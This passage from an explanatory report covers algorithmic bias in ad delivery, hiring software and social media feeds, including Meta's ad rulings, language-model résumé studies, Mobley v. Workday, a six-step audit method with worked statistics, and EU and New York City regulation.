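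Meta has now given that software more control over who sees these ads by opening the categories to Advantage+ Audience, a tool that looks for promising viewers beyond the audience an advertiser suggests. The tool had been off-limits because of anti-discrimination rules, according to The Thread's *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, an advertising agency's newsletter. From July 2026 it is on by default for new campaigns in these categories, but advertisers who have constrained the audience must choose whether to use it. The paired experiments found skew even when advertisers targeted everyone, so a ban on targeting by sex would not prevent this tool from introducing skew.

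The government had also promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations while the settlement lasted. That promise was due to lapse with the agreement, but a new federal case looks unlikely because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. A skewed audience with no discriminatory motive behind it is a typical basis for a disparate-impact claim.

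### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have gone further than the American settlement, which contained no finding that Meta had broken the law. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in several countries without targeting them by gender. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Women's rights groups took the results to the authorities.

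In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion in a decision published that November. The term "indirect discrimination" fits because Meta's rule of showing an ad to whoever seems likely to respond does not mention sex.

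Meta has pointed to its ban on targeting job ads by gender, but that ban does not address complaints about how its software chooses who sees the ads. The company said it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options. Neither body can fine Meta or force it to change its software, so the decisions matter mainly as support for a later court case.

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the District of Columbia on similar evidence, alleging that it steered for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users and public universities' ads towards white users. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* relies on local anti-discrimination and consumer protection law, so it does not depend on federal enforcement. In July 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

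### Swapping names on résumés

Pairing also works on hiring software. Researchers take one résumé, change only the name to suggest a different sex or race, and see whether the score changes. Economists have long sent such pairs to human employers. With language models, researchers can run hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but the results conflict.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely the two match. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%.

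Studies of chatbots have often found the opposite for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. A three-point gap is large if an employer interviews 10% of applicants, because it would mean 130 interviews per thousand applicants instead of 100.

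Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 occupations and swapped the names between them. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name about 57% of the time. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so if a test always lists the man first, a preference for the first candidate could look like a preference for men.

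Racial bias can also favour Black candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top candidates, the model favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Suppressing the model's internal representation of race and sex reduced the gaps to below 2.5%.

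Some of this conflict probably arises because the software performs different tasks. In some studies it scores how closely a résumé matches a job description, and in others a chatbot judges the applicant. Developers train chatbots in ways that may change how they respond to signs of race or sex. The models, names and prompts also differ between studies. A result for one model and prompt is therefore poor evidence about another, so an employer would have to test the combination it uses and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

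Name-swap tests also miss many forms of discrimination. A model might treat two names alike and still mark applicants down for a women's college, a gap for childcare or an early graduation date. Many employers leave the final choice to a person, but that person may not correct the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates with the help of simulated recommendations, and they followed severely biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

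### Mobley v. Workday

None of these experiments examined the commercial products that screen most applicants, because outsiders can seldom submit paired résumés to them at scale. A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, may come closer to examining one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him, one in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

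Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions and that it only sells them software. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The agent theory matters because one supplier's ranking can affect applicants to thousands of employers that may not know how it works.

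In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had been turned down through Workday's system since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday said in a court filing that its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections in that period. In July she extended the case to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

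Preliminary approval means that the applicants have enough in common to be told about the case and join it. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge has not ruled on that question. The judge can also reconsider the approval once both sides have exchanged evidence. Mobley's own rejections cannot prove that the software discriminates, because he might have lost out to better-qualified people each time. To prove disparate impact, the applicants will need what the hospital's auditors had: the scores, the ages of the people scored, and a measure of who was qualified that is independent of the software.

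## How to test a ranking system for these failures

A company that runs a ranking system, or a hospital that buys one, can compare scores with outcomes without waiting for a lawsuit like the one against Workday. Outsiders can carry out parts of the six-step procedure below, and several laws now require companies to do some of the same work.

### Step 1: Write down the outcome, the proxy and who could be harmed

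The team should begin by briefly writing down the outcome it wants, the proxy the software will use, when the two could diverge, and who would be harmed if they did. For a video app, the wanted outcome might be that viewers are glad the next day that they watched, and the proxy might be expected watch time. These diverge when a video is hard to stop watching but leaves people feeling worse. Teenagers who stay up late and people with eating disorders would be among those most at risk. The team could test for this by asking viewers the next day whether they are glad they watched.

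Defining the wanted outcome vaguely causes problems later. *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, Xenidis's report for the Council of Europe, lists the choice of target, inputs, fairness measure and cut-off among the points where developers can introduce discrimination. Her example is welfare fraud software in which the category of "risk" itself reflected stereotypes about people living in poverty. "Overpayments, whether or not anyone investigated them" describes the wanted outcome better than "risk" and makes clear that records of past investigations measure something else.

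The team should choose its measures before it sees any results. ProPublica and Northpointe both cited accurate figures about COMPAS but reached opposite conclusions because they used different measures. A company that picks its measure afterwards can usually find one that makes its system look good.

### Step 2: Compare outcomes at equal scores

To check whether a score means the same thing for everyone, analysts sort people into narrow bands by score and compare the groups' outcomes within each band. If it does, people with similar scores should have similar outcomes whatever their group. Analysts need a measure of the outcome that is separate from the label. The hospital audit exposed label-choice bias this way, by comparing patients' illnesses instead of their bills.

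Suppose a university offers free tutoring to the students it expects to use its study centre most. It treats visits as a sign of need, but students with jobs have less time to visit. In the year before the programme starts, the university compares each student's predicted visits with their exam results.

| Score | Failed an exam, students without jobs | Failed an exam, students with jobs |
|---|---|---|
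| 20–39 | 8% | 17% |
| 40–59 | 20% | 35% |
| 60–79 | 34% | 52% |

Students with jobs who score 40 to 59 fail about as often as students without jobs who score 60 to 79. With a cut-off of 60, the university would offer tutoring only to the students without jobs. It should compare the groups' failure rates before the programme starts, because tutoring may lower the failure rate of everyone above the cut-off and make their scores look too high.

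Many operators have no outcome data for the people they rejected, who may differ from those they accepted. An employer can collect some of this data by interviewing a small random sample of people below the cut-off and hiring those who do well. Training the software on the same sample also weakens any feedback loop.

The method also works for feeds, where analysts compare kinds of post instead of groups of people. They take posts with nearly equal scores and ask users whether they wanted to see them. If users wanted 60% of the posts about hobbies and 40% of the posts about politics, the score overstates how much they value political posts relative to hobby posts.

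### The four-fifths ratio

When no outcome data exist, auditors often compare selection rates. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests the procedure may be discriminatory. If an employer interviews 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%), the ratio is 0.73, so the employer should investigate.

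The ratio is easy to compute, but it can mislead in several ways.

- **Small numbers:** If an employer interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6. One more woman would raise it to 0.8, so the result depends heavily on chance.
- **Large numbers:** If 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply and the employer interviews 30% of the men and 25% of the women, the ratio is 0.83. The employer passes, although 2,500 more women would have had interviews at the men's rate.
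- **High selection rates:** If a landlord accepts 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, but the second group is four times as likely to be rejected.
- **Several stages:** A ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages passes every time, but the overall ratio is 0.61.

The ratio also does not account for who was qualified, so the biased hospital score would have passed. It leaves out people who never applied because an advertising system did not show them the job.

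### Step 3: Measure amplification against a stated baseline

Twitter's researchers measured amplification by counting the users who saw a set of posts. Another common formula uses shares of the posts that people see:

Amplification = (share in the ranked feed ÷ share in the baseline) − 1

Suppose that posts from untrustworthy sources make up 6% of a platform's ranked feed. The table shows how the result depends on the baseline.

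| Baseline | Untrustworthy share of the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed from followed accounts | 4% | +50% |
| The same ranking without predicted replies | 5% | +20% |
| Last year's ranking | 7.5% | −20% |
| Random sample of all public posts | 8% | −25% |

The measured amplification depends on the baseline. A critic who compares the ranked feed with what followed accounts posted could truthfully report that the platform amplifies these sources by half, while the company could compare it with everything on the platform and truthfully report a reduction of a quarter. Comparing the feed with last year's ranking shows whether things are improving. Only a comparison with the version without predicted replies isolates the effect of one part of the formula, so that baseline is the most useful for an engineer deciding what to change.

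EU law offers another possible baseline, because the largest platforms must let users choose recommendations that do not rely on profiling. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says platforms should present the profiled and unprofiled options equally. It also says they should stop collecting data to profile users while the unprofiled option is switched on. If companies follow this advice, the unprofiled feed will be a cleaner comparison, though it need not be chronological.

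A company should report amplification both as a ratio and as a difference between shares of the feed. Ratios can exaggerate changes in rare content. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% of a feed is an amplification of 200%, but it adds only two posts in every 10,000. Ratios are also unreliable on small samples, because they are undefined when the baseline is zero. If someone sees 20 posts a day and 4% of posts are toxic on average, they will see no toxic posts on about 44% of days. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues therefore used ratios for overall results but subtracted one share from the other for single days.

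Labelling errors can also hide amplification. Suppose 6% of posts in the ranked feed and 4% in the chronological feed are untrustworthy, an amplification of 50%. Software that finds 90% of these posts but wrongly flags 3% of the rest would measure 8.2% and 6.5%, an amplification of only 27%. To catch this, analysts can label a random sample from each feed by hand. Morosini and colleagues checked their software for political and polarising posts against 200 hand-labelled posts.

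### Step 4: Keep a holdout and ask users

Measuring amplification shows what people see but not whether they are better off. To find out, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an older or simpler ranking, as Twitter did for years. The comparison needs to be long because novelty wears off, habits take time to form, and people gradually follow accounts they found through the ranking. New users chosen for the holdout should therefore enter it on the day they join.

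The holdout group's feed should keep the company's safety rules, such as demoting sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, which Facebook's chronological feed did not do. Dropping these rules would expose people in the holdout to avoidable harm, and the company could not separate the effect of ranking by engagement from the effect of removing a safeguard.

The company should survey both groups as well as count their clicks. If the new ranking increases visits by 4% but the share of users who say their last visit was worth the time falls from 62% to 58%, a company that looked only at visits would launch it. The questions can cover particular posts, the whole visit, or attitudes such as warmth towards the other political party. Few people answer surveys, so analysts should check that response rates are similar in both groups.

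Even specialists find it hard to choose what to measure. In an April 2026 lecture on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan discussed the difficulty of constructing outcome measures and how much the work relied on toxicity scores. These scores can miss a calm post that spreads a lie or flag a rude joke between friends.

A holdout also misses effects that reach everyone, such as politicians writing angrier posts because the new ranking shows such posts to more people. To detect these effects, a company could change the ranking in only some countries or regions, although it would then have far fewer units to compare.

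### How many people a test needs

The effects of feeds on attitudes are often small, so a test can easily miss them. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth finding, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For an effect of 0.03, the test needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. An effect half that size would require four times as many people.

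Surveying people more than once can reduce the number of people a test needs. Most of the variation in a survey about political warmth comes from lasting differences between people that are unrelated to the experiment. If researchers survey everyone before the change, they can adjust for those differences. If answers before and after the change have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation (0.8²), and the test needs about 6,300 people per group. Averaging three surveys after the change as well reduces random variation in people's answers and lowers the number to about 4,000 per group, if every pair of surveys has the same correlation.

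An earlier survey reduces the required sample size less when the outcome changes from day to day, as mood does. With a correlation of 0.3 between surveys, the requirement would fall only to about 15,900. If the effect fades between surveys, averaging them will understate its peak.

A holdout can be smaller than these numbers suggest, because the company compares it with a much larger group. Without an earlier survey, the company needs about 8,700 survey answers from the holdout to detect an effect of 0.03. If 5% respond, it has to invite about 174,000 people, so a 1% holdout would be enough on a platform with 20 million users.

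### Step 5: Look separately at heavy users and small groups

In another invented example, nine people each see ten posts and a tenth person sees 410. The nine see nothing harmful, but 41 of the tenth person's posts are harmful. Harmful posts make up 8.2% of all posts seen, while the average person's share is 1%. A reader can't tell from either figure that one person saw all 41. A company should therefore also report how many people saw more than a set number of harmful posts, and what share of harmful views came from the heaviest 1% of viewers.

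Analysts should define groups using information from before the test. If a company classifies people as right-wing because they click on right-wing posts, its ranking has already affected who is in the group. Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each test account a political leaning in advance.

Looking at many groups produces false alarms, so analysts should check any surprising result on new data before acting on it.

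Results that show no significant effect need equal care. A comparison with 500 people in each group has at least 80% power only for effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, six times the effect in the earlier calculation. If such a comparison finds no significant change among teenagers, for example, the ranking could still be harming them.

### Step 6: Repeat the tests and log every change

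Xenidis recommends testing before, during and after deployment, and involving civil society groups and equality bodies. One round of testing is not enough, as Amsterdam found when it tried its welfare model on new applications and the bias reversed.

The company should also keep a dated log of each change to the formula, the training data, the safety rules and the software that labels content, including the reason for the change and the test results from before and after it. The log should include temporary changes. The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 arose because the published account of an experiment had not mentioned them.

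Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in harm. If each of 20 updates increases views of harmful content by 1%, each increase may be too small to detect, but together they add 22%. A holdout group of users who stay on the original ranking would reveal the total increase.

### Which test finds which failure

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
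| Outcomes at equal scores | Label-choice bias | People with no recorded outcome; bias in the outcome measure |
| Four-fifths ratio | Large gaps in selection | Whether the people selected were the right ones; who never applied |
| Amplification | A ranking that promotes a kind of content | Effects on beliefs; influence already present in the baseline |
| Holdout with surveys | Engagement rising while satisfaction falls; changes in attitudes | Effects that reach everyone; very rare harms |
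| Separate results by group | Harm concentrated in a few people | Groups nobody thought to examine; small effects in small groups |
| Randomly selected people or posts | Mistakes that a feedback loop keeps repeating | Rare cases, unless the sample is large |
| Paired ads or résumés | Different treatment of near-identical cases | Bias that works through details the pairs do not vary |
| Change log with repeated tests | Problems introduced by an update | Changes that staff do not record |

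An operator can use amplification and group results to find out whether its feed repeatedly recommends extremist material, and to whom. No test in the table can establish that a feed caused a particular person to commit violence.

### What outsiders can obtain

Outsiders cannot run a company's holdout, and they have lost access to some data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended academic researchers' free access to its data interface in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. She argues that outsiders need better data to tell whether new protections for teenagers work.

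Testers can still use test accounts, but maintaining them takes effort. Morosini and colleagues routed each account through an internet address in the right place, varied its browsing times and built a system to recover accounts that X had locked. They also worked with a law clinic, because collecting data this way can break a platform's terms of service.

Real people can donate data by installing a browser extension, or by requesting their own records from a company and passing them on to researchers. These data can show what the volunteers saw, and researchers can also survey them. But volunteers differ from other users, extensions usually miss phone apps, and a downloaded history may leave out recommendations that the person ignored.

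Published code can show which actions the ranking formula rewards, as X's release did. It usually lacks the users' data and may lack the trained model that makes the predictions. Outsiders cannot be sure the company runs the same version or has switched on every part of it. Code is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test with test accounts or donated data.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

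The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to do some of this testing and let others check it. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

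Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks from their algorithms. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

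Article 40 lets researchers ask a company for data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, it has also let researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data for studies of systemic risks.

The law does not define "data", however. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregated data rule out some of the most useful tests. One million views of videos about self-harm could mean that a million people saw one each or that a thousand people saw a thousand each, and the second case is far more worrying. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a September 2026 conference talk, calls Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

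### Risk assessments that measured the wrong thing

The European Commission's case against TikTok shows how a company can complete a risk assessment without testing the risk. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that officials said this was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

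TikTok's 2025 risk assessment accepted that repeated viewing of similar videos could harm people even if each video was within the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the evidence behind the assessment. TikTok uses software that is meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the assessment did not specify how much repetition the software allows. To support its conclusion that the remaining risk was "medium", TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number does not measure the risk from runs of permitted videos. TikTok also counted how many people used its safety tools but did not measure whether the tools helped them.

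A direct test would be to watch a video to the end and count how many of the next 50 are about the same theme, with the software on and off. Researchers could run this on test accounts without exposing anyone to harm. TikTok could then check its real users' viewing records for the longest runs of videos on the same theme.

The table lists DSA actions that involved ranking, risk assessment or researchers' access to data.

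| Company | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading verification badges, its record of ads, and researchers' access to public data |
| Temu | Fined €200 million, first half of 2026 | Assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | Fined €550 million, July 2026 | Illegal and unsafe products |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
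| TikTok | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Repeated recommendation of harmful themes |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Scam advertisements |

None of these fines was for how a social media feed ranks posts. The closest was against Temu, an online marketplace. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Temu relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether its own recommender promoted illegal products. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu has since agreed to examine this and to use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work.

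Repeating an assessment every year achieves little if the company does not act on it. In the scam case, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta and TikTok can still contest the preliminary findings against them.

Some of the independent audits have been critical. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running, after the site again refused to check every visitor's age. But Scott and Jahangir point out that the assessments and audits do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its process even if nobody measured the harm.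 The company also pays the auditor, as Meta paid the consultancy that reviewed its Variance Reduction System.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

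The law does not set a ratio that employers must achieve, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. The law also does not require auditors to compare scores with how well people later did the job, so the audit can miss label-choice bias.

Few employers appear to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

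The city did little to check whether companies complied. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Rejected applicants can rarely tell that software was involved, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

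### The EU AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act will impose wider duties on developers of risk scores. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software that targets job advertisements, filters job applications, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits. The list does not include ordinary social media feeds. Developers of listed systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight.

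These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council gave the changes final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery or toys.

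The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until the duties begin, European employers and public agencies must still follow existing discrimination and privacy law, which the Dutch authorities used to act against the tax office's childcare benefit model.
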